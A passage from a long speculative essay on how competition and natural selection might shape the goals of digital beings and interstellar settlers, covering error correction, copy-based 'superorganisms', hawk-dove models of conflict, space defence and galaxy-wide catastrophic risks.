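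A different deal might still work. The pure expander could burn its own home galaxy but agree to take only five of the new ones. The welfare maximizer would then have no reason to burn anything. The expander would get 5.9, as before, and the welfare maximizer would get 6. The welfare maximizer could also give up part of a new galaxy to make the offer more attractive. Such a deal requires a border that both sides respect and an expander that will accept territory in place of speed, so an expander that valued speed above everything else would refuse.

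The incentive to burn resources fades as space fills up. Suppose only one new galaxy were left to take and the rival burned. The welfare maximizer would have one galaxy if it saved its resources, or 0.6 if it burned them and took half of the new one, so it would give up the new galaxy. The paperclip maximizer would do the same, but the pure expander would still burn. With these figures, burning is not worthwhile for the first two if fewer than 1.8 new galaxies are at stake.

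### Handicaps in particular goals

The table treats the paperclip and welfare maximizers as equals. Other differences between goals could put one of them at a disadvantage, even in a race without pure expanders.

A being whose morals forbid lying, stealing or breaking agreements has fewer strategies to choose from than one that will do anything. Crawford notes that fanatics are more likely to seize power ruthlessly and silence opponents, so they could be dangerous even with a small following. But he also expects people with good values to be more willing to compromise and cooperate, which could bring them more influence. Honest beings may find partners more easily, and the advantage of breaking promises shrinks once others learn to expect it.

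The winning strategy might itself cause harm, for example if the fastest way to settle a galaxy uses vast numbers of miserable workers or requires a tyranny. A paperclip maximizer would be indifferent to this harm, but a welfare maximizer would have to subtract the misery from whatever good it hoped to do later, and might reasonably decide to expand more slowly. Liberal societies have competed well over the past century, but this is weak evidence about which political systems would be most competitive among digital beings, since the record is short and covers only humans.

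Some goals require keeping others alive. A civilisation that wants to protect biological humans has to keep them warm, fed and safe from radiation, and an enemy can threaten them. A paperclip maximizer has nobody to protect. It can replace a damaged factory, and it can shut one down to save energy without losing anything it values.

Beings that care less about value drift use fewer resources to check for it, as noted in the reply within the decoupling argument. They may also move into new territory earlier, or adopt new designs for themselves while others are still testing those designs.

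Some goals also spread more easily by persuasion than others. Crawford points to fanatical movements that offered a simple, emotional message and a strong sense of belonging, and grew quickly in frightening times. Careful, impartial concern for others may appeal more in peacetime. Persuasion matters most among digital beings that can change each other's minds, and much less between star systems that rarely communicate.

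The last handicap is caution. Crawford argues that people with good values who care about the distant future have particular reasons to hesitate before drastic action. They take seriously how large and uncertain the consequences could be, and they are unsure whether they would endorse their own values after more thought. A less reflective being may launch its craft first, even if doing so is a mistake by its own standards. If the first to arrive keeps a system, a civilisation that spends 1,000 years in careful thought could lose a great deal of territory.

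Some of these handicaps also affect beings whose goals aren't good. A sadist that wants to keep its victims alive has dependants too, and a dictator may use a lot of resources to keep its successors loyal. A paperclip maximizer could have rules about how it obtains steel. Pure expanders have an advantage over beings with nearly any other goal, good or bad.

Pure expanders are also a convenient choice of rival. Anyone who wants to show that the strategy-stealing assumption fails can search every possible goal for one that does better than their own, and such a goal almost certainly exists. But selection can act only on beings that exist, and there may never be a being with that goal. If the first settlers want many different things but none of them wants growth for its own sake, the pure expander may never appear.

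A desire to expand for its own sake could develop gradually, though. Somebody who spends a lifetime making money for a good cause may come to love making money. Similarly, a lineage that expands for thousands of generations in order to make music could begin to value expansion itself. Each small step might make it slightly more willing to use up resources or skip a check. Whether selection has time to reinforce these steps depends on how many generations the settlement takes and how faithfully the settlers copy their goals.

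There may also be no single most competitive goal. Hasty settlers might reach empty star systems before careful ones, then lose those systems to raiders. Careful settlers might be able to keep the raiders out. Each type would then do well against one rival and badly against another, so which type became common would depend on which others were present.

### What "most ambitious" would mean

Karnofsky's prediction that the most ambitious beings would populate the galaxy can still hold, but "ambitious" then covers a wide range of goals. Selection works most clearly against beings that are satisfied with a little. A being that wants only one star system will stop when it has one, however well it can plan. Selection also works against impatient beings, because they use their resources early.

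A being that always has a use for another star is in a much better position than one that eventually has enough. It may want the star for happy lives, for paperclips or for launching more craft, but for most of the race its reason would make little difference to how fast it travels. It falls behind a pure expander mainly when taking the next star would use more resources than the star is worth to it, when the winning strategy requires something it refuses to do, or when keeping its goals intact takes time. Where these disadvantages are small, a being that wants resources as a means may compete about as well as one that wants them as an end. Ambitious beings could then fill the galaxy while disagreeing completely about what to do with it.

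## Exact copying and cooperation among copies

Even if beings with many different goals expand equally well at first, selection over thousands of generations could make their descendants more extreme than any of the founders. Digital minds could slow this down because they can copy themselves almost without error, which leaves selection few new differences to act on. It could also slow because copies of the same mind may put their group's interests ahead of their own, which reduces competition within the group.

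### How a vote removes errors

A computer stores a mind as a long string of 0s and 1s. Radiation or worn hardware occasionally flips one of these bits. A simple way for the computer to correct such errors is to keep three copies of the string and compare them regularly. Wherever one copy differs from the other two, the computer changes that bit to match them.

Suppose each copy of a bit has a chance p of flipping between one comparison and the next, and the copies fail independently. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three have flipped. The chance of this is:

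3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If p is 1 in 1,000, the vote fails about 3 times in a million. Each comparison also repairs any copy that differs from the other two, so the next period almost always starts with three correct copies.

The table applies this to a mind of 100 terabytes, or 8 × 10^14 bits. It assumes one comparison a year and an invented error rate of 1 in 1,000 per bit per year.

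| Copies | Chance that the vote on a bit fails in a year | Wrong bits expected in the mind after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 800 billion |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 2.4 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 8 million |
| 25 | 5 in 10^33 | 4 in 10^18 |

With 25 copies, the chance of even one wrong bit after a billion years is about 4 in a billion. But this assumes the copies fail independently. If all 25 are on one planet, a single disaster can destroy them all, and a fault in the vote-counting program can corrupt every copy. In the discussion around *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contributors ask what would correct errors in the corrector, and then in the corrector's corrector. One answer is to keep several copies of the corrector too, and have them check one another.

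Karnofsky cites *Value lock-in notes*, by the physicist Jess Riedel (2021), for the argument that error correction could make a digital society extremely stable. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later argued in *AGI and lock-in* that institutions run by AI could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Such an institution would store its goals digitally, correct errors in them and keep copies in many places. They think only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could then interrupt it.

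Intelligent action includes attacks by rivals, so their claim does not rule out the military competition that Karnofsky had in mind. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson adds that even a power with no rivals on Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years.

Error correction might also put a lineage at a disadvantage if it used a lot of resources. Finnveden thinks a civilisation would be seriously less fit if it had to use 25 bits in place of every bit it produced or worked with. Protecting only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take far fewer resources. If those files made up a millionth of everything the civilisation stored, keeping 25 copies of them would increase its storage by only 0.0024 per cent. Finnveden also suggests that stability may help a civilisation compete, just as avoiding cancer usually helps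 an animal.

### Why faithful copiers would barely evolve

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, was replying to Perry Metzger, who had predicted that natural selection would continue wherever competitors for limited resources could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, objected that this says nothing about how strong the selection would be. He measured its strength with Price's equation:

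change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, so it is large only if both vary substantially. Suppose half of a population scores 4 for ambition and half scores 6, and the more ambitious half leaves 10 per cent more copies. The average score then rises from 5 to about 5.05 in one generation. If careful copying made the differences in ambition and in number of copies each a thousand times smaller, the average would rise about a million times more slowly.

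Yudkowsky applied this to tiny machines that build copies of themselves. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had proposed encrypting the machines' building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all the decrypted instructions. A copying error would produce a useless machine instead of a slightly different one. Even if a machine's body was assembled wrongly, its offspring would receive the original instructions. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, had also recommended strict copying, without mixing designs between parents, to stop such machines from evolving.

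Some faults could still spread without any change in the instructions. A robot arm that failed to attach one carbon atom might build another arm with the same fault. Yudkowsky imagined that such a fault helped a machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, an advantage of one part in 100 million. One machine would need about 233 doublings to become 10^70 machines, one for every atom in the galaxy by Hanson's estimate. By then, the fault would have made its lineage larger by less than two parts in a million. For comparison, Yudkowsky says a gene with a 3 per cent advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population.

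Once the machines have used up all the available matter, new ones can appear only if old ones free some up. Selection therefore requires a substantial part of the population to die and be replaced repeatedly. Yudkowsky thought that machines that had consumed the Earth might go through less than one full generation before the Sun died.

An economy of copied workers could create and delete millions of digital beings a day. But if every new worker is copied from the same stored file, this turnover produces no new variation, so the population doesn't evolve.

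### Differences that exist from the start

Yudkowsky was describing what it takes for evolution to build complex new features. A reader who commented under his post pointed out that selection can have dramatic results without building anything new. If a few self-copying machines lack the circuit that makes the others stop, they will keep multiplying after the rest have stopped, without any further change. The reader said that among Hanson's colonists, too, a type that is very rare at first could eventually dominate the frontier.

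Exact copying would not prevent this, and could even make it more reliable, because a perfectly copied advantage lasts as long as circumstances favour it. In the earlier example of two lineages, the faster one went from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent of the population in 1,380 years, although neither lineage changed.

Exact copying limits how extreme the winners can become. If the founders' scores for ambition range from 1 to 10 and their copies never change, selection can at most fill the galaxy with beings who score 10. With new variation, their descendants might eventually score 50. Under exact copying, Karnofsky's "most ambitious" would mean the most ambitious of the founders, who might be quite ordinary people.

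The choice of founders and the first division of territory would therefore matter a great deal. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a post from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the first allocation of star systems would strongly influence the final one, even if owners later traded some systems or gave them away. It puts the chance of an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI, beginning within ten years at more than one in three. Many of the technologies that help values persist could then arrive in quick succession.

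The founders might also choose to change, since digital beings can redesign themselves without waiting for useful mutations. Yudkowsky similarly argues that corporations get their complex features mostly from human planning, while bankruptcy only removes some of the failures. Freitas and Merkle wanted to prevent evolution in machines partly because they expected evolving hardware to gain abilities faster than centrally planned hardware. A lineage that forbids all change may avoid bad mutations but still fall behind lineages that allow it.

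Suppose a frozen lineage grows at 1 per cent a year. A rival starts at the same rate but redesigns itself at the end of every century, adding a tenth of a percentage point to its growth rate each time. After 1,000 years, the rival is about 90 times as large as the frozen lineage. If each redesign has a 5 per cent chance of changing the rival's goals, its original goals have a 63 per cent chance of surviving the first nine redesigns, but less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 100. A lineage might accept this risk if it thinks only a few centuries ahead, or if it fears its neighbours will take the risk anyway.

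Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects crowding to make it hard for groups to refuse changes that raise productivity but also raise the risk of insanity or altered values. Where most groups live near subsistence, a small gain in productivity lets a group expand enormously, and falling slightly behind can ruin it, so competition could force nearly all of them to adopt such changes.

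Staying the same is a disadvantage only while there are useful changes to find. Hanson's model of interstellar settlement assumes that technology has almost stopped improving, and a lineage that froze its design at that stage would lose very little. Goals are therefore most at risk before technology matures.

After that, selection may favour beings that resist change. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Hanson quotes, argues that dominant cultures tend to entrench themselves, so the world increasingly fills with cultures whose traits help them persist. Faithful copying could be one of those traits.

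### Keeping goals while learning

A perfect copy stops being identical to the original as soon as it starts work. It meets people, solves problems and forms memories, and after a thousand years it may want quite different things. Error correction can't prevent this, because learning isn't a storage error. A program that reversed every change would also erase everything the being had learned.

The problem would be much easier if a mind kept its goals in a separate file. It could then improve the rest of itself freely, and 25 copies of the file would be enough to protect the goals. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman's paper, Hanson doubts that large minds can generally separate their values from their other parts. When the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

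Even a separate file would need interpreting. Suppose it contains an instruction for a lineage to fill star systems with music. Over a million years, the lineage's idea of what counts as music could change completely while every bit of the file stayed the same.

A stored copy of the founder could settle such disputes. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a comparison with the US Constitution, which the Supreme Court interprets today. An institution built on advanced AI could instead, in effect, ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant. For digital beings, this would mean running a fresh copy of the founder, explaining the question, recording the answer and then deleting the copy before it could change.

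However, the founder may not understand a society a million years later, and whoever explains the question to the founder can influence the answer. The lineage would have to check the explanation as carefully as it checks the file.

A lineage could also keep most of its members from learning. Shulman suggests replacing each copy after a short period of work with a fresh copy of the same saved state. This would suit guards, accountants and others with familiar jobs, but scientists would have to pass on their discoveries in writing, and the next copy would need time to read them.

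### Groups that put the group first

Shulman builds on this practice to describe what he calls a superorganism, a group of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He thinks selection would favour such groups because their members' willingness to be deleted makes the group more productive.

Human workers get tired, bored and distracted. A superorganism could save a worker's state at the moment of greatest productivity, start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. A superorganism could also have thousands or millions of copies learn a skill in different ways, then delete all but the best and reuse the others' computers. Self-interested copies would try to escape, which would make both methods hard to use.

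Loyal copies can also limit their own numbers. If a group develops an excellent worker and the worker's copies multiply freely, wages fall to subsistence and the group earns little from its research. A superorganism that limits its numbers can keep its profits and pay for further research, without relying on courts to stop illegal copying.

Some people might already be willing to live in this way. A survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman also suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life. Loyalty could even begin in self-interest, because a being who is about to become two copies, and cares equally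 about both, has a reason to make them care about each other.

These groups would move selection to a higher level. The following example, with invented figures, starts with 200 beings in two groups. Selfish members always multiply 10 per cent more than loyal members of the same group, but everyone does better in a group with many loyal members.

| Group | Loyal at first | Selfish at first | Loyal later | Selfish later |
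|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly loyal | 90 | 10 | 180 | 22 |
| Mostly selfish | 10 | 90 | 10 | 99 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 190 | 121 |

The share of loyal beings falls within each group, but their share of the whole population rises from 50 to 61 per cent because the mostly loyal group grows much faster. If this continued long enough, selfish members would take over the mostly loyal group and its advantage would disappear. This often makes cooperation among animals fragile.

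A superorganism can prevent the takeover by making every new member from a saved loyal state and deleting old members before they change much. A worker who becomes selfish leaves no descendants, because the next worker is copied from the saved state. Competition among members then has almost no effect on the group's character, and selection acts mainly on differences between groups.

Hanson thinks Shulman exaggerates how far this would go. He sees strong loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones, in biology and in human organisations. A brain has more unified values than a family or a species, and a firm has more unified values than a nation. Even groups that share all their values can coordinate badly. If all copies come from one mind that is fairly good at everything, each may be worse at its job than a specialist, and nobody has an easy way to merge what many specialists have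 learned into one mind.

Hanson also thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits. A being could agree before its creation that it would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. A society of digital beings needs property rights anyway, to prevent theft between unrelated lineages, and applying them among copies of the same mind would cost little more. He expects copying to produce somewhat larger organisations than today's, but not one that covers a civilisation.

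Distance makes his objection stronger. Copies in one building can compare saved states every hour, but a message between copies on opposite sides of the galaxy takes about 100,000 years to arrive. A superorganism might govern a star system while its distant colonies become separate groups. If so, the galaxy could hold billions of such groups, each peaceful within its borders but competing with the others.

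### Whether loyal groups would be less aggressive

Shulman illustrates the danger with two powers that have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will completely destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. For self-interested individuals, starting such a war means a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, losing nine tenths of its members is no worse than routine deletion, because it can copy the survivors as soon as it has built new computers with the spoils of war. Recovery would take about 3.3 doublings, or less than seven weeks if its industry doubled every two weeks.

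A third power makes such a war less attractive, because for several weeks the attacker would have only a tenth of its former strength and a neighbour could conquer it before it recovered. An enemy that could destroy all of a superorganism's saved states might also deter it, even if it does not value its individual members, because losing every saved state would threaten its shared aims. Such deterrence would be hardest against a superorganism with hidden backups around many stars.

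Loyalty within a group can make war more likely by removing the fear of death that restrains individuals, but it does not give the group a motive for war. A group that only wants to make music in its own star system might be willing to lose 90 per cent of its members and still have no reason to attack anyone.

The same loyalty could help groups keep the peace. Shulman imagines two distrustful nations, each run by its own superorganism, that want to limit dangerous technology. They could send joint inspection teams containing copies from both sides. Every inspector could raise an alarm independently, and all messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. The nations would regularly reset the inspectors to their saved states, so each side could admit them without revealing military secrets that would help the other attack.

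### Cooperation among yeast and language models

Biologists have used yeast to test whether cooperators can spread into empty territory faster than defectors. The cooperators release an enzyme that breaks down table sugar outside the cell, and much of the resulting food drifts to their neighbours. The defectors save resources by not making the enzyme and live off the food the cooperators produce. Datta, Korolev and colleagues found in *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation* (2013) that cooperators became more common at the front of an expanding population and could outrun an advancing wave of defectors.

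In *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation in an experimental Prisoner's Dilemma*, Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013) set up a competition in which yeast cooperators lost to defectors when the population was not expanding. In colonies spreading over a surface, the cooperators became more common. The two types separated into sectors as they grew, so cooperators mostly helped other cooperators, and the cooperators' sectors advanced faster and overtook the defectors'.

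The yeast result gives some support to Hanson's suggestion that a long race could favour cooperating threads of colonists. But the yeast won by cooperating with relatives and crowding out all other yeast. A frontier of digital beings could likewise select for those that are generous to their neighbours but leave nothing for outsiders. Colonists in separate star systems might also have much less to share than cells a fraction of a millimetre apart.

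In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested cooperation among language models, which can explain their choices. The models played a game in which the recipient of a gift gains more than the donor gives up, and players can see how others have recently behaved. The most successful agents passed their strategies to the next generation. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. When players could spend some of their resources to punish others, only the Claude groups earned more as a result.

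Results also varied between runs of the same model, so small differences at the start could affect whether cooperation developed. All three models are now old, and each group contained copies of a single model, so the experiment is weak evidence about how newer models or mixed groups would behave. But it suggests that the character of the founders matters even when selection works the same way on all of them.

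### Whether wealth makes cooperation easier

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) argues that advanced societies and AIs would tend to cooperate for the same reasons humans do. He imagines four equally skilled foragers, two who share and two who do not. On the first day, one of each pair finds plenty of food and the other finds none. The lucky sharer feeds her partner, while the unlucky non-sharer dies. When the luck later reverses, the sharers help each other again, but the remaining non-sharer has nobody to ask and dies too.

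A being with plenty of resources loses little by sharing some of them. Vallstrom says that the benefits of many resources grow only logarithmically, so going from 10 star systems to 100 would be worth no more than going from one to 10. He therefore expects societies to cooperate more as they grow richer, and suggests that old civilisations may have no reason to settle whole galaxies. This could explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens if they are likely to exist.

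His evidence about humans is mixed. In one study, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. People also reject unfair offers less often when more money is at stake, which he counts as cooperation. But in experiments where one player alone decides how to divide a sum, players give away a smaller share when the sum is larger, and in some studies people are more willing to lie for bigger rewards.

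Selection can also reward growth that does little for the being itself. A hundred star systems may make their owner hardly happier than ten, but they can support ten times as many copies. As with voluntary limits on reproduction, if most civilisations held back, any that kept growing would have room to do so, unless the others agreed to stop them or had already claimed the remaining systems and could defend those claims.

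## Whether attack pays between star systems

Owners of star systems can keep them only if attackers would lose more than they gain. This also determines whether selection favours aggression as well as ambition. A settled system is harder to take than an empty one because its occupants can see an attacker coming, shoot back and rebuild.

### How much fighting a population can support

In the 1970s, John Maynard Smith and George Price used a simple game, now called hawk-dove, to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious injury. The game can only illustrate conflict between star systems, because nobody knows what each side would gain or lose.

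Two beings want the same system, which is worth V. A fighter attacks until it wins or loses, and losing a fight costs C. A yielder leaves if the other side attacks. When two fighters meet, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect (V − C)/2. A fighter takes the whole prize from a yielder, who gets nothing but also loses nothing. Two yielders share the prize. With V = 20 and C = 100, the average results are:

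| | Against a fighter | Against a yielder |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | −40 | 20 |
| Yielder | 0 | 10 |

If nearly everyone yields, a fighter gains about 20 per meeting while its neighbours gain 10, so fighters become more common. If nearly everyone fights, a yielder gets nothing while its neighbours lose 40, so yielders become more common. The mix stops changing when both types do equally well. If p is the share of fighters, this happens when:

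p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

The solution is p = V/C, or 20 per cent with these figures, so aggression survives but does not take over. At that level, everyone gains an average of 8 per meeting, compared with 10 in a population without fighters.

If V is greater than C, fighting does take over. With V = 200 and C = 100, two fighters can expect 50 each, while a yielder who meets a fighter still gets nothing. Fighting is now the better choice whatever the other side does, even though everyone would get 100 if they all yielded.

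Beings can also follow a rule of fighting for any system they hold and leaving any system that someone else holds. Suppose each being is the holder in half of its meetings. With V = 20 and C = 100, those who follow the rule never fight each other and gain 10 on average. A fighter among them gains 20 when it is the holder but loses 40 when it is the newcomer, so it loses 10 on average and dies out. The rule works only if both sides agree on who came first, which could be difficult if two craft land at opposite ends of a system within days of each other. It also fails when the prize is large enough. With V = 200, a fighter among rule-followers gains 125 on average, while the rule-followers gain 100.

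For a settler choosing where to go, V is the extra gain from taking an occupied system instead of flying to an empty one. That gain is small while empty systems are plentiful and grows as the galaxy fills. C depends on what the attacker can lose. Shulman's superorganisms accept the loss of copies and keep hidden backups, so they might lose only a fleet, which could be worth far less than a star. V would then exceed C, and the game as described would predict constant war.

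But the game gives both fighters an even chance. If an attacker wins with probability w, attacking a determined holder pays only if:

wV > (1 − w)C

At even odds, an attack pays only if the prize is worth more than what the attacker would lose in defeat. If the attacker wins one time in ten, the prize has to be worth more than nine times that loss, and if it wins one time in a hundred, more than 99 times. At such long odds, even a superorganism that can easily replace a fleet would need a very good reason to attack.

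### Why a settled star might be hard to take

Hanson assumes that conquest rarely yields a net gain because defenders have the advantage. Even a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources to defend than an attacker would need to build and send seeds with a good chance of capturing it. He also thinks that travel between oases usually takes too many resources for an invasion to be worthwhile, even for very patient invaders.

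In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković expects defenders to have an advantage of several orders of magnitude in watching the enemy, supplying their forces and concentrating them where needed. An attacker has to send everything across interstellar space, while the defenders have a whole star system's resources at hand. He makes an exception for a huge difference in technology, which he thinks is highly unlikely between two groups descended from humanity.

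The faster the attacking craft, the less warning the defenders get. If they can see the launch, they learn of it when its light arrives, before the craft does. For a distance of D light years and a craft travelling at a fraction v of light speed, they have D(1/v − 1) years of warning. The table assumes two neighbours 10 light years apart. Its last column gives the energy, in millions of tonnes of TNT, that each kilogram of the craft would release if it hit something at full speed.

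| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Flight time | Warning | Impact energy per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 years | 90 years | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 years | 10 years | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 years | 2.5 years | 14 |
| 0.99 | 10.1 years | 37 days | 131 |

Defenders would have decades to prepare for a slow invasion but little time for a fast one. Fast invaders, however, would have to stop before they could occupy anything, which takes a lot of fuel. Even a 30-gram machine would need about 13,600 kilograms of craft and fuel to stop from 80 per cent of light speed, by Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate. The machine would then have to defeat an industrial economy that had been growing for centuries.

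Ćirković adds that desperate defenders could destroy everything in their system except the star, leaving little to plunder. Suppose a system has 100 units of resources and attackers must use k times as much as the defenders to take it. If the defenders use s, the attackers gain 100 − s and use ks, so an attack stops being profitable once s reaches 100/(k + 1). If the defenders can also destroy nine tenths of what remains, they need to use only 10/(k + 0.1) to make an attack unprofitable.

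| Attacker's spending needed for each unit of defence | Defence needed | Defence needed if losers can destroy nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 33 | 5 |
| 1 | 50 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 91 | 50 |

If defence has a strong advantage, an owner can make attack unprofitable by spending about a hundredth of its wealth, and selection would favour owners who spend about that much and attack nobody. If attack takes fewer resources than defence, owners have to spend most of their wealth defending it. The threat of destruction helps defenders in every case, but only if attackers believe it. Defenders who would rather surrender than lose everything might need an automatic system to carry out the threat.

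Attackers also have easier targets than occupied systems. Ćirković notes that even if settlers had occupied 99 per cent of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended. If every star had an owner, going to a neighbouring galaxy might still make more sense than fighting for a system in this one.

Defence should be weakest just after a landing. In the earlier short-hop example, a colony needed 50 years before it could build its first seed, and an attacker who arrived in the tenth year would meet little resistance. Hanson expects those who fall behind the leading edge to fight over newly occupied oases, and to devote more resources to weapons, observation and manoeuvring than the leaders do. He also says that predators and parasites might live off the settlers. Selection could therefore favour aggression in a band behind the front, even if aggression does little for the leaders or for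 long-settled systems.

The later, better ships that might overtake early settlers could, Hanson adds, also overrun their colonies.

### Weapons that destroy without capturing

An attacker that only wants to destroy a rival avoids most of these difficulties. Its craft does not need to stop, so it needs no fuel for braking and all of its mass can serve as a projectile. If the 13,600 kilograms in the earlier estimate struck at 80 per cent of light speed, they would release as much energy as about 195 billion tonnes of TNT. Hanson accepts that an attacker might have enough resources for such weapons even though it would not have enough for conquest.

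The defenders' best protection may be to move. An attacker 10 light years away sees its target as it was 10 years ago, and a beam of light takes another 10 years to arrive. In those 20 years, a habitat in open space accelerating at a millionth of Earth's gravity could end up 2 billion kilometres from where the attacker expected it, about 13 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Hanson expects colonists who face effective long-distance weapons to hide and to choose unpredictable destinations.

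Large structures cannot easily dodge an attack. A swarm of solar collectors has to stay close to its star, and attackers can predict where the star will be. If the most productive structures are also the easiest to hit, defenders have to either risk losing them or use smaller, less efficient ones, which would reduce their output even if nobody ever attacked.

It isn't clear that anyone could build a beam weapon that works between stars. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes the political scientist Daniel Deudney's warning that giant lasers could strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. Deudney thinks strikes over greater distances would no longer be this quick. The post replies that a delay might not matter if the energy still arrived, but leaves open whether beams could do such damage between stars.

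These weapons might therefore matter most before anyone settles the galaxy. Rival powers within one solar system would be close enough to surprise each other, and a victory there could decide who launches the first craft. Aggression might then influence who founds a galactic civilisation, even if it gave the founders' descendants no advantage.

An attacker also gains less from destroying a rival than from conquering it. Suppose 100 equally strong lineages share a region and one of them destroys another. If the survivors divide the empty territory equally, the attacker's share rises only from 1 per cent to about 1.01 per cent, and the other 98 gain just as much without using any resources on the attack. If there are only two lineages, the attacker's share rises from half to everything. So destructive weapons favour aggression mainly where a few large powers face each other, or where an attacker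 is ready to occupy the ruins before anyone else can.

A small attack might set off a far more destructive physical process, such as a supernova or the collapse of a large body into a black hole. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay. Physicists do not know whether empty space is in its lowest energy state. If it is not, a sufficiently violent event might tip a small region into a lower state, and the change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Ćirković calls this pure speculation until physicists have a more complete theory. One participant in an online discussion of competition between value systems put the chance that someone could trigger something like vacuum decay at about 40 per cent, based on what well-informed people had said.

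Vacuum decay would not help its user take territory, so selection cannot favour beings that trigger it. Beings might still gain by threatening to trigger it, if others believed the threat and gave way. Those in a hurry would have less to lose from carrying it out. A being that wants to use a region's resources within 1,000 years may not care much about a collapse that arrives later, whereas its patient neighbours would lose nearly everything they had planned for.

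### An 80 per cent guess

In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded to the view that the best futures would require strong limits on pure expanders. He put the chance that space combat would favour defence in most respects at perhaps 80 per cent. On that estimate, leaving pure expanders completely alone would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. He agreed that the world would need serious precautions if defence turned out to be weak, or while nobody knew whether it was.

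The expected loss is 20 per cent if pure expanders take almost everything when defence is weak and almost nothing when it is strong. But a defence advantage protects only systems that are already occupied, and pure expanders could still win a larger share of the empty ones. If they took a tenth of the galaxy's value when defence is strong, the expected loss would rise to 28 per cent.

Other participants asked why he was so confident. The discussion produced a short version of the argument above, that targets in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever reaches a system first can hold it with a small part of that system's resources. Another participant saw a contradiction in believing both that defence is strong and that vacuum decay may be possible. The reply was that the advantage of defence concerns attacks meant to gain resources, and vacuum decay would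 not gain anyone resources.

That answer makes the definition consistent but omits the danger of vacuum decay. Greenblatt listed this as a separate problem because agents with very few resources might be able to use it to destroy everything unless somebody policed every region. He thought it could destroy about as much value as pure expanders would. His 80 per cent estimate covers only conquest, so a galaxy safe from conquest could still be destroyed by vacuum decay. The estimate is also one person's judgement, with no calculation behind it.

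### Many settlers and one fatal mistake

The more star systems people settle, the more chances there are for someone to start a disaster that could destroy a galactic civilisation. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that this makes such a civilisation's eventual destruction almost inevitable unless government is extremely widespread and effective. His examples include self-replicating machines, vacuum decay and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

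The argument depends on how risks add up. If N independent systems each have a small chance p of starting a galaxy-wide disaster in a century, the chance that none of them does so in t centuries is about:

e^(−Npt)

With 100 billion systems and a risk of one in a trillion per century from each, the galaxy has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving any one century. Its chance of surviving falls to 37 per cent over 1,000 years and to less than one in 20,000 over 10,000 years. A single system with the same risk would probably last for trillions of years. An accident or a careless experiment would be enough to destroy the galaxy, even if nobody were aggressive.

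A reader of the post replied that most of the proposed disasters either allow some defence, as self-replicating machines do, or rest on doubtful physics. If a disaster is impossible, p is zero however many systems there are. The formula also assumes that the settlers act independently. If exact copies of one cautious mind governed every system, they would probably all refuse the same experiment, but they would also share any dangerous blind spot.

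Another commenter thought that spreading out could save some settlers. By the time such risks had added up, craft might be flying away from Earth in many directions at a large fraction of light speed. A disaster that spreads no faster than light might never catch the most distant ones, particularly as the universe's expansion carries the regions they reach further apart. This could prevent complete extinction, but it would do little to protect anyone who stays in our galaxy. A disaster that began near the galaxy's centre and spread at light speed would reach every part of the main disc within about 50,000 years, whatever kind of being lived there.

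### War without greed

Fear can also give a peaceful being a reason to attack. In a 2018 article in Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued that settling space could make human extinction more likely. Deudney's book *Dark Skies* inspired the argument.

Torres expects settlers to diverge as they adapt to different planets and artificial habitats, redesign their bodies and minds, and develop separate languages, religions and governments. Eventually they might be unable to judge each other's intentions. Some might doubt that the others were conscious, and see nothing wrong in harming them.

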